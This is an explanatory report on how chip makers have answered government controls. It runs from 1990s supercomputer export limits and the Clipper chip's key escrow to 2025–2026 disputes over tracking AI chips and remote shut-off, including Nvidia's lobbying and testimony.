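# How chip makers have responded to government controls on their products, from 1990s computer export limits to AI chip tracking

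## What governments ask of chips and how vendors can answer

Semiconductor chips process and store data in computers, phones, cars, hospital scanners and weapons. Many are "dual-use", the legal term for goods with both civilian and military applications. Since the Cold War, governments have tried to limit who may buy the fastest chips, what chips can do, and who can monitor or disable them after the sale. The companies that have to respond are vendors, meaning firms that design or sell chips or sell the phones and computers built on them.

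Most of the record is American. Modern US export controls began in 1940, when Congress authorised the President to restrict shipments of military equipment. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), Congress followed this wartime measure with a general peacetime Export Control Act in 1949, and in the same year the United States and its main European allies set up a committee to coordinate what they would withhold from the Soviet bloc. These controls applied to goods crossing a border. From the 1990s officials also asked for changes inside the product, as with the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass in December 2026, would require vendors to keep track of advanced AI chips after export.

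### Rules on sale and rules on function

A sales rule governs a transaction and a function rule governs what the product does. The main forms of each are these:

| Rule | Governs | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Sale | Government permission before a vendor ships a product to certain countries or buyers |
| Performance threshold | Sale | A licence for any product above a measured level of computing speed |
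| Quota | Sale | A ceiling on how many chips a buyer or country may receive |
| Built-in access | Function | A way for the government to read what the device protects |
| Identification | Function | A serial number or cryptographic identity that an outsider can read |
| Location verification | Function | A check on where the chip is after sale, by signal timing, software reports, attestation or inspection |
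| Remote shut-off (kill switch) | Function | A means for someone other than the user to stop the device |
| Operating licence | Function | A renewable digital permission without which the chip stops or runs slower |

A compute cap limits the computing power that a chip, buyer, country or training run may have. A government can impose one by rationing sales or by having the vendor build the limit into the hardware.

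Governments tend to adopt function rules when sales rules fail to stop chips from being diverted. A licence binds the people who sign for the shipment. After that, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, has to find any diverted chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route, in which a shell company or distributor legally imports AI chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. BIS has few staff to trace these shipments. A chip that reports its location, or that will not start without permission, does part of that work.

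Nobody knows when a chip is made whether a smuggler will buy it, so the mechanism has to go into every chip, including those bound for customers no government suspects. Building a separate version without it is expensive. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that designing a leading AI processor costs upwards of $500 million on one recent generation of manufacturing technology, and projects more than $700 million for the next. A function rule aimed at one country therefore changes the product for all buyers and exposes them all to any security risk the mechanism brings. However, a law can cover data-centre chips and exempt game consoles, and a vendor can leave a software mechanism off some units much more easily than one etched into silicon.

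In CSIS's reading, vendors worry less about the cost of function rules than about foreign buyers coming to see American chips as instruments of American regulation and looking for another supplier. CSIS estimates that location checks would cost under $1 million for a software update and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers that do the checking, which is very little compared with the design budget. A mechanism that needed new hardware would be a bigger burden, because such design changes typically take two to three years.

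There is some evidence for that worry. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in the H20, a processor Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a way into a device that its user does not control and may not know of. The regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track their users or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor and said it had never built such functions. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the episode is better evidence of how a rival government will use the issue than of how ordinary customers feel about such functions.

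Sales rules can also change a product, but through the vendor's own choice. If the law sets a performance threshold, a vendor may design a slower chip that falls below it, and customers elsewhere go on buying the faster one.

### What a vendor can do

A vendor faced with either sort of rule has roughly eight responses:

- Public opposition: it argues against the rule in blog posts, speeches, open letters or testimony.
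- Private technical negotiation: its engineers and lawyers tell officials what is feasible and bargain over the wording.
- Lobbying on the limit: it accepts that there will be a rule and asks for a higher threshold, a narrower definition or a later deadline.
- Redesign: it builds a product that measures just under the threshold.
- A voluntary substitute: it offers a measure of its own, which may make the rule look unnecessary.
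- Quiet compliance: it does what the government asks and says little about it.
- Litigation: it asks a court to strike the rule down or narrow it.
- Leaving the market: it stops selling the product, or stops selling to the country.

A vendor can combine these responses, and Nvidia has used most of them. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* publicly opposes a hard-wired shut-off, calling it "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and accepts only optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia also responded to government controls with a redesigned chip, the H20. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by late 2026 Nvidia had also stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip that Washington would license for China.

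The voluntary substitute came on 30 November 2026, three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a Senate committee over chips that had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they hold and where, for Commerce Department audits. This is hard to reconcile with the blog post, because software that the vendor requires is not optional for the customer. But the tool is still software, and CBS News describes it as checking chips and does not mention switching them off, so Nvidia has kept its position on kill switches.

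Neither Nvidia nor any other chip vendor appears to have sued over the AI chip rules, partly because of how the United States makes them.

### How the United States makes a control

The President's authority over dual-use exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An earlier statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the system going until the 2018 act, which has no expiry date. Congress passed the act as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), which cites the act as the basis for its own powers. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that under the act Commerce keeps a Control List of restricted items, requires licences for them, and investigates violations.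 Congress does not vote on the control thresholds. Commerce can block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

Most federal agencies have to propose a rule, take public comments and then defend the result in court if someone sues. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from the ordinary requirements for public comment and judicial review, with narrow exceptions. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but it may do so after the rule is already in force. If a court reviews a BIS decision, a 2020 regulation (reproduced in Visual Compliance, 2020) lets the government show the judge classified evidence in private, without the other side present, which would make a lawsuit less attractive to a vendor.

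The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, shows how loose the process can be. It took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before BIS published it as an interim final rule, a type that can take effect before the agency has considered comments. Vendors had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the new administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The text was still in the federal regulations in April 2026, which shows that vendors can get relief from a control without a repeal if they can persuade the Commerce Department not to enforce it. In May 2026, GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

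Vendors also have a regular way to persuade BIS, through technical advisory committees that include industry members. *Emerging technology rule forthcoming from BIS*, a trade-press report, identifies the chairman of one such committee as an export compliance officer at Hewlett-Packard.

Congress can overrule all of this by statute, and it prefers to do so through the NDAA, which has passed every year for half a century. Members attach their own measures to the House or Senate version. Negotiators then reconcile the two texts, and the leaders of the committees responsible for each subject must agree to what stays in. The White House usually lobbies for changes at this stage, and vendors have reason to do the same. In September 2025 John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), wrote to congressional leaders about the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers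 priority in buying advanced chips. Neuffer (2025) complained that its sponsors had added it outside normal committee review, called its requirements impossible to meet, and asked that the final bill leave it out. The final bill omitted the act, after what Eastland describes as a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House.

The following year, the Senate's defence bill carried three chip measures: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China; and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. The administration did not endorse them, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House wrote additions to one and that officials gave technical feedback on another. On 3 December 2026, the bills received the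 last consent they needed from a committee chairman. By then, the toolmakers had won one concession. An earlier draft would have banned them from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would let them do so with American permission.

An NDAA clause can also remain in force after the dispute that produced it has ended. Before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) raised its speed limit for exported computers, the President had to send Congress a report, because the NDAA for fiscal 1998 still required one.

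### Who speaks for the industry

SIA is the most outspoken group lobbying for chip makers. Isaacs (2025), its vice president for government affairs, told the Senate that it represents 99 per cent of the US semiconductor industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms based elsewhere. Such a broad association needs a position its members can accept, and they can more easily agree to oppose mandates in general than agree on the details of any one mandate. Lobbying through SIA also lets members avoid taking public positions themselves. CSIS found in 2025 that Nvidia and its American competitors AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed nor endorsed the Chip Security Act. SIA opposed it by name the following March.

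The members do not all want the same things, so a statement from "the industry" represents only the firms that signed it. A chip designer with large sales in China loses more from a China rule than one without. Device makers sell to the public and want to protect their reputation for privacy; HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares Nvidia's stance with Apple's refusal to give the FBI a way into iPhones. An American cloud company waiting for processors might have benefited from the GAIN AI Act. Some firms would profit directly from function rules. ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, citing NBC News, reports that six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to Congress in support of the Chip Security Act.

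### What counts as evidence of a vendor's position

Four sorts of record show where a vendor stands: public statements, testimony, lobbying disclosures and product decisions. They regularly disagree.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) called the proposed mechanisms for location checks ["new, untested, and potentially infeasible"](#). Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, remembers a different answer.

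Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the company's chips, but never put it in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language account of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

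These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A technology can be feasible to develop and still be untested, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objected to a blanket mandate on all its members, some of whom may find the work harder than Nvidia would. But the same facts would also fit if Nvidia preferred to have the association refuse on its behalf. Foster's recollection cannot settle which explanation is right, and he has a stake in the question because he is trying to pass a bill.

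A company's lobbying can likewise diverge from its public statements. "I've said repeatedly that we support export control," Huang told reporters in December 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). At about that time, Nvidia was working to kill the GAIN AI Act, though one can favour export controls and still oppose that one. A year later Senator Jim Banks, the bill's champion, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Federal lobbying disclosures would not confirm the senator's figure on their own, since they list the issues a company lobbied on and the total it spent, but not the amount spent on each bill or which side the company took.

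Testimony is more reliable than a press release because lying carries legal penalties, but witnesses can say they don't remember. After Huang's session with two House committees, one chairman said the phrases he had heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Nvidia's general counsel appeared the next day, and lawmakers said he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Both sessions were closed, so these are the lawmakers' accounts.

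Product decisions deserve the most weight because they cost money and customers can check them, but the motive behind them can be hard to identify. A vendor that stops selling a chip in China may be obeying Washington, giving in to Beijing or responding to poor demand.

### How the cases were chosen

The nine cases that follow were chosen by hand and are not a representative sample. Eight concern a demand that a government made or proposed about the sale or function of chips and the devices built on them. The other, included for comparison, concerns serial numbers, shut-offs and speed limits that chip makers built themselves. All nine are documented well enough to compare what vendors said with what they did.

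That last condition skews the record toward public fights, which produce hearings, open letters and newspaper stories. A vendor that quietly adds a feature at an official's request may leave no record beyond the feature itself. Proposals dropped in private meetings are also missing, and the public knows about Foster's conversation with Nvidia only because Foster chose to describe it. Counting these cases would therefore overstate how often vendors resist, and it would not reliably show how often resistance works.

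## Export limits on fast computers, 1990–2006

In 1992 a vendor needed a licence to export a computer from the United States if the machine could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. By 2002 vendors could ship China a machine almost a thousand times faster without a licence. Computer makers lobbied for higher limits throughout this period and got most of what they wanted. Their one serious setback came in 1997, when Congress tightened the rules after American machines turned up in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

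### Supervised supercomputers

Supercomputers entered the export debate in the mid-1970s, when Cray Research began to sell them. The worry was that weapons designers could use one to test a nuclear device by simulation instead of exploding it, as Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, that these simulations depend on data from real explosions. The worry therefore applied most to countries that had already tested weapons.

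Once Japan could also build supercomputers, the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 on safeguards for sales to third countries. American vendors negotiated their exports with a group of agencies led by the Commerce Department. Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid- to late 1980s because there were few machines, they were very large, and buyers needed the vendor's support long after the sale, which made secret use difficult.

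Export licences typically fixed where a computer had to stay and how the buyer could use it, and US officials were supposed to visit and check, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). For the more sensitive destinations, the buyer also had to sign a security plan, a requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) retained. In 1991, a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences proposed that US officials also read detailed logs of activity on American computers in Russia.

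Cray's attempt to sell to India shows what vendors disliked about the system. The company applied for a licence to export a supercomputer there in 1990, and the review dragged on until the deal collapsed in 1993. By then India had built its own machine and was marketing it against Cray's. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the case "a horror story". Advocates of tighter controls replied that the delay had held back India's covert nuclear weapons work. They added that India had to build its own machine because nobody else was selling an equivalent, so Cray had lost no order to a foreign rival. The claim about weapons work is hard to check because Johnston attributes it to an unnamed US official. The point about rivals is fair but incomplete, since India itself became a competitor to Cray.

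In Johnston's account, vendors complained more about delay and official discretion than about the safeguards. They lobbied for a legal definition of "supercomputer", hoping it would stop the Defense Department from interfering with sales of less powerful machines. In 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations a second. (A floating-point operation is a calculation on numbers with a movable decimal point, the usual kind in scientific work.) Vendors spent the next fifteen years trying to raise that threshold.

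### What MTOPS measured

In the early 1990s officials moved to a different measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. CTP is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer could do in a second if nothing slowed it down. The calculation started from each processor's theoretical speed, gave credit for operations on short numbers as well as long ones, and then combined the figures for all the processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1998) said that a higher result meant more raw capacity "in principle". CTP did not measure a machine's actual performance on a particular job.

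Intel's 386, a standard desktop chip around 1990, ran at about 6 MTOPS. The 1992 rule defined a supercomputer as a machine that reached 195 MTOPS, about thirty times as fast. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit.

CTP had faults that grew worse as chips changed. Chip makers began adding circuits for sound and video, which do many operations on short numbers. CTP counted all of these operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later estimated that this overstated a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The formula also arguably undervalued vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which weapons laboratories prized, compared with collections of ordinary processors. It also left out how fast a machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors,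 which often determines how quickly the work gets done.

Officials knew much of this by 1995, but the government kept using MTOPS for another decade. That year, *Building on the Basics*, a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense departments, concluded that faster technology and its spread around the world had made MTOPS a poor basis for control, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary. For the short term, the study recommended a lower and an upper limit, based on which military applications mattered and which machines nobody could realistically control.

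### Limits by country

The computer industry lobbied hard during the 1992 presidential campaign and the first year of the Clinton administration. A Sun Microsystems executive complained in June 1993 that American makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines engineers used, were losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean firms outside the Western control system. That autumn the administration redefined a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and would accept only 1,500, the figure the United States used in its general definition from 1994.

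In October 1995 the administration made a larger change and sorted countries into four tiers. Vendors could ship any computer to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, without a licence. Tier 2, including South America and South Korea, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 4, the embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea, could buy practically nothing. The arguments of the next decade were about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Its limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military customers and 7,000 for civilian ones.

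| Announced | Level above which an export needed a licence | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Exports generally |
| October 1995 | 2,000 (military buyers) or 7,000 (civilian buyers) | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 (military, from February 2000) or 12,300 (civilian) | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian) | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000, all buyers | Tier 3 |
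| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |
| December 2005 (US rule April 2006) | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Tier 3 |

Because the rules treated military and civilian buyers differently, vendors had to start deciding whether a customer was civilian. If a seller decided that a Russian customer for a 5,000 MTOPS computer was civilian, the sale needed no licence and no official reviewed it.

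### The Chelyabinsk-70 sale

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller was Silicon Graphics, a California company that had taken over Cray the year before. Mikhailov boasted that the computers were ten times faster than anything Russia had had. Press reports put their speed at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for a military buyer. GAO calculated that the laboratory could link them into a system of 9,000 or perhaps 14,000 MTOPS.

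Silicon Graphics had not applied for a licence. Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, said the Russians had told the company the machines were for environmental science. He admitted "serious judgmental errors" and said the firm had been naive not to recognise the customer's formal name. However, a 1995 Commerce Department handbook of Russian military facilities listed the laboratory under that name, and the laboratory's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. By January 1998 the Justice Department was investigating.

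McCracken may have been telling the truth, but that would still point to a weakness in the 1995 system, which relied on vendors to find out who their customers were even though doing so could lose them a sale. The government had refused Hewlett-Packard and IBM permission to sell to the same ministry. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia still obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the licensing rules and installed them at a second weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre.

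Congress responded in November 1997 with the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. A vendor had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, whoever the buyer was. Officials from five agencies had ten days to object, and a single objection required the vendor to apply for a licence. The President could raise the threshold only by justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. The industry opposed the measure, and the White House threatened a veto before backing down.

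The act also required the Commerce Department to visit every such computer after delivery, which was the period's most ambitious attempt to monitor machines after sale. In January 1998, a Senate subcommittee's Republican majority reported that nobody had inspected any supercomputer exported to China, before or after the sale. The department's first proposal, that month, was to have buyers report on themselves. Vendors objected that the draft rule was unenforceable against foreign companies, and one executive said, "This is wacko." Gary Milhollin, a campaigner for tighter controls, thought the rule was absurdly weak and compared it to the card that comes with a blender.

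Later in 1998, Washington and Beijing agreed on terms for inspections, but the Chinese government decided when they took place. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of more than 700 checks, some on computers no longer fast enough to need controls. The backlog arose partly because Congress had required a visit to every computer above a speed that ordinary products were about to reach. In July 1999 the White House expected tens of thousands of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to be on sale within months. That October, Congress let the inspection threshold rise along with the notice level.

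### Apple's controlled computer

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a computer for homes and design studios, in 1999, a few months before the notice level was due to rise. TechJunkie gives the 450-megahertz model a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, which was 39 per cent over the notice level at the time. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, told an audience that the company was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide", according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*.

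That overstated the restrictions. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), a fact sheet from that July, sets out the rules in force. *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), issued in August by the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed BIS), put the new civilian limit into effect. For a civilian customer in China, the licence threshold was now 12,300 MTOPS, more than four times the G4's rating. Apple could ship to such a customer ten days after giving notice, unless an agency objected. A Chinese military customer needed a licence. A customer in Iran could not have bought the G4, but the embargo there also covered much slower computers. Tier 3 had about 50 countries and Tier 4 had seven, which is probably where "over 50" came from.

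Apple used the export rule in an advertisement for the G4. Tanks surrounded the computer while a narrator explained that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time in history. The advertisement ended by calling competitors' Pentium PCs "harmless". The weapon claim was exaggerated, since the Commerce Department controlled computers as dual-use goods, not weapons. But the joke depended on viewers finding the rule ridiculous, and by 1999 a rule written for supercomputers did look odd when applied to a desktop computer. The notice level rose to 6,500 in February 2000, which put the G4 below it.

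### The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports

Apple also belonged to the industry's main lobby on export limits, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Other members included IBM, Intel, Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Sun, Silicon Graphics and several trade associations. The co-chairmen were Lou Gerstner, chief executive of IBM, and Lawrence Weinbach, chief executive of Unisys.

In the 1998 academic study *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer wrote that effective controls depend on three premises. Some important security problems must need very fast computers, countries of concern must have the skill to work on those problems, and the machines must have features that make them controllable. The coalition concentrated its arguments on the third premise.

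The coalition's best evidence was that mass-market computers would soon exceed the limits. In a February 2000 press release, *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal*, the coalition welcomed a rise to 12,500 MTOPS but warned that the new figure would soon be obsolete. Intel planned to release its Itanium processor, rated at 6,132 MTOPS, later that year. An ordinary business server with four Itaniums would be rated at 23,731, nearly double the new limit. The formula credited the server with about 97 per cent of the four chips' combined speed, regardless of how well they worked together in practice. In August the administration announced a limit of 28,000, well above the server's rating.

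Officials largely accepted this reasoning. The White House had already said in 1999 that chips sold in huge numbers through many channels could not be controlled, and that there was "no definitive line" between militarily useful and harmless levels of computing power. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on fast computers, but he left them in place because the 1998 defence act required them.

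The coalition also argued that a control is pointless if buyers can get an equivalent product from another country, a condition known as foreign availability. Richard Lehman, who headed a business group called the Emergency Committee for American Trade, told Congress in 1993 that a company cannot prove foreign availability until it has already lost market share. He wanted the government to act on forecasts instead. This was reasonable, especially if, as a Sun witness testified the next year, a product sold for an average of only 18 months. But it would make officials rely on predictions that vendors were best placed to supply.

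Vendors also argued that buyers who could not get one fast computer could cluster many slow ones, using parts that were sold openly in the 1990s. The American Electronics Association said in 1993 that customers could upgrade a workstation into a supercomputer like "a Lego set". By 1997 China had reportedly done something similar, buying computers of about 1,900 MTOPS, just below the limit, and adding circuit boards to take them over it. Vendors cited such cases as proof that controls were futile, but their opponents thought they proved the need for tighter ones.

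### What the auditors found

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, had to review the government's reasons each time the threshold rose, and it usually found them inadequate. In 2000 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, it said that officials had never stated which security interests the limits protected, and that it could not assess the justification for the 1999 increase. In *Export Controls* (2001), it also found the rise to 85,000 inadequately justified.

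GAO's most damaging report, in August 2002, examined the increase in the export limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The change began with a letter from the coalition in August 2001. The President's report to Congress then justified the new limit by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium processors, which approach 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies as makers. GAO contacted all ten and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys, whose chief executive had co-chaired the coalition in 2000, was producing such a server. Several of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or market for it.

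Defence officials told GAO that industry representatives had predicted that these servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would take over the Chinese market if the limit did not change. The Commerce Department did not test the claim with a formal study of foreign availability, and senior officials said they lacked the resources for one. Little money appeared to be at stake. By the department's own count, it received 16 licence applications in total for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001, and approved 15. Japan, the only other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

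GAO also found almost nothing in the President's report about what China or Russia might do with the computers, although the law required an assessment. Machines at or below the new limit could handle 98 per cent of the US Defense Department's military computing. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS would already significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The officials who wrote the President's report said the limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control.

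In the administration's reply, the Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded gaps in the justification but said that clustering had made control impossible anyway. GAO countered with an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which had found that clusters did not match purpose-built machines. Clusters were also hard to run without a vendor's software.

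None of this proves that the higher limit did any harm, and GAO did not claim that it had. But the vendors' case had become much weaker since 1999, when a Macintosh exceeded the notice level. The 190,000 limit was roughly 16 times the speed of even a fast desktop computer of 2004, so vendors could not justify it by pointing to mass-market products. They had also complained of unfair competition, but the new limit left them freer to export than their rivals, because the other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary forum that coordinates dual-use controls, still had a limit of 28,000. Those countries agreed to match the American figure in December 2002.

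### The measure of 2006

Vendors wanted Congress to repeal the 1998 requirements, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal. They had more success in seeking a replacement for MTOPS, which few people still defended. In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments examined which computers their programmes relied on and how those machines performed in tests. The Wassenaar countries adopted the resulting formula in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added it to American rules the following April.

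The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is the peak rate at which a computer can add and multiply 64-bit floating-point numbers, in trillions a second (teraflops), multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for all others. It excludes operations on shorter numbers. With the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, a vector machine needs a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and a machine built from ordinary processors above 2.5. The weights are rough averages from tests, but they shifted the burden from commodity clusters, like those China had already built, to the special-order machines that weapons laboratories used.

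The bureau estimated that the dual-core Itanium chips vendors expected to be making by the end of 2007 would each score 0.0384. A buyer in Tier 3 could therefore put 19 of them in one computer without a licence. That score came from chip makers' projections, which the negotiators also used to set a separate limit of 0.04 for computer software and technology.

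## The Clipper chip and key escrow, 1993–2000

The export limits on fast computers governed who could buy them, but in April 1993 the Clinton administration asked for a change in product design. It wanted makers of telephones, and later of computers, to protect their customers' communications with the Clipper chip, an encryption device designed by government engineers, while federal agencies kept copies of the keys. This was a form of key escrow, in which a third party holds keys so that the government can obtain them. AT&T was the only company to sell a finished product built on it. Much of the rest of the industry fought the idea, and by 2000 the administration had given up both key escrow and most of its limits on exporting encryption. Nvidia was still citing the idea as a warning in 2025.

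### AT&T's encrypted telephone

The plan grew out of a dispute over the TSD-3600D, a device AT&T announced in 1992. It sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone who owned the same device. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own published cipher for unclassified data, and neither criminals nor police with a warrant could listen in. Matt Blaze, who was then starting out as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and eavesdropping agency, hurriedly drew up an alternative when officials learned of AT&T's plans.

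The NSA built on earlier work. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the federal standard for the technology, refers readers with a security clearance to a May 1991 technical report on the cipher. The FBI was also pressing for action. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 FBI report that called for encryption that police could decrypt in real time, and for a ban on all other encryption.

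Officials persuaded AT&T to replace DES with the Clipper chip. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the redesigned boxes, which sold for over $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the DES model. On 16 April 1993, the day the White House announced the chip, AT&T (1993) said it was "pleased to be the first company to publicly commit" to Clipper and would use it in all its secure telephones except those it designed for classified government work.

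### How the chip worked

An encryption device scrambles a message with a cipher, which is a fixed procedure, and a key, which is a secret number. Clipper's cipher, called Skipjack, used keys of 80 binary digits, or bits. The chip added a second mechanism that sent the government an encrypted copy of each call's key:

1. After manufacture, a programmer loaded each chip with a serial number, a device key that no other chip had, and a "family key" common to all compatible chips. The chip accepted these values once and then locked them in.
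2. Two escrow agents each generated and stored one component of the device key. One agent was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, and the other was the Treasury Department. Neither could work out the device key from its own component.
3. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a session key for that call alone. The chips used it to encrypt the speech with Skipjack.
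4. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This held the chip's serial number, the session key encrypted with the device key, and a checksum for detecting tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key. A receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a valid block.
5. To listen in, police recorded the call and its access field, opened the field with the family key, and read the serial number. They gave the number to both escrow agents along with proof of legal authority. Each agent released its component, and the police combined the two to rebuild the device key. With that they could recover the session key, and with the session key they could decrypt the call.

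The NSA classified Skipjack, so customers and most vendors could not examine it. NIST explained in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that adopted the standard, that the cipher was classified because publishing it would let anyone build a device that used it without the escrow feature.

To reassure the public, the government let a small panel of outside experts study Skipjack, the chip's cipher. They concluded that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack by trying every key to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES. A Skipjack key was 24 bits longer than a DES key, so a search would take about 17 million times as many attempts. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, making up that difference takes 36 years, which matches the panel's estimate. The estimate covered only Skipjack's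 strength, not the security of the escrow agents' records.

The chip also had to protect its secret contents from anyone who took it apart. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who led the panel and supported the plan, called it "tamper-proof" in her technical summary, *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993). NIST was more cautious, citing estimates that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the current chip's protections.

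One company or trade group objected that once police had a phone's device key, they could decrypt everything the phone had ever sent or would send later, even if the court order covered only a month. NIST replied that administrative procedures would have to prevent this, though designers could add technical limits to later chips. It did amend the standard so that both directions of a call used the same session key. With different keys, police would have needed court orders against both speakers to hear the whole conversation.

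### What was voluntary and what was not

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the plan "a voluntary program", and legally it was. Vendors did not have to build the chip into their products, and the 1994 standard did not require even federal agencies to use it. According to a NIST press release (1994), the standard allowed agencies to specify escrowed encryption when buying equipment without having to waive the DES standard, as they previously would have.

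Vendors that adopted Clipper had few options in how they used it. Any company making the chips needed NSA approval, the standard required encryption to be implemented in hardware, and equipment had to transmit the access field unaltered.

The administration used government purchasing and export controls to make the voluntary adoption of Clipper attractive. It paid for some of its purchases with assets the Justice Department had seized from criminals, and officials hoped that large government orders would make Clipper the market standard. US law treated encryption as a munition, so a vendor needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history of the decade's encryption disputes, report that the department denied most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits, apart from special categories such as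 software for protecting financial data.

Blaze remembers Clipper as the incentive that accompanied this pressure, a strong cipher that vendors could export freely. The export terms were narrower when the standard came out. Clipper products still needed State Department licences, and the exports NIST described were to American companies and individuals operating abroad. Wider export, including sales to foreign customers, was one option in a policy review that had not finished.

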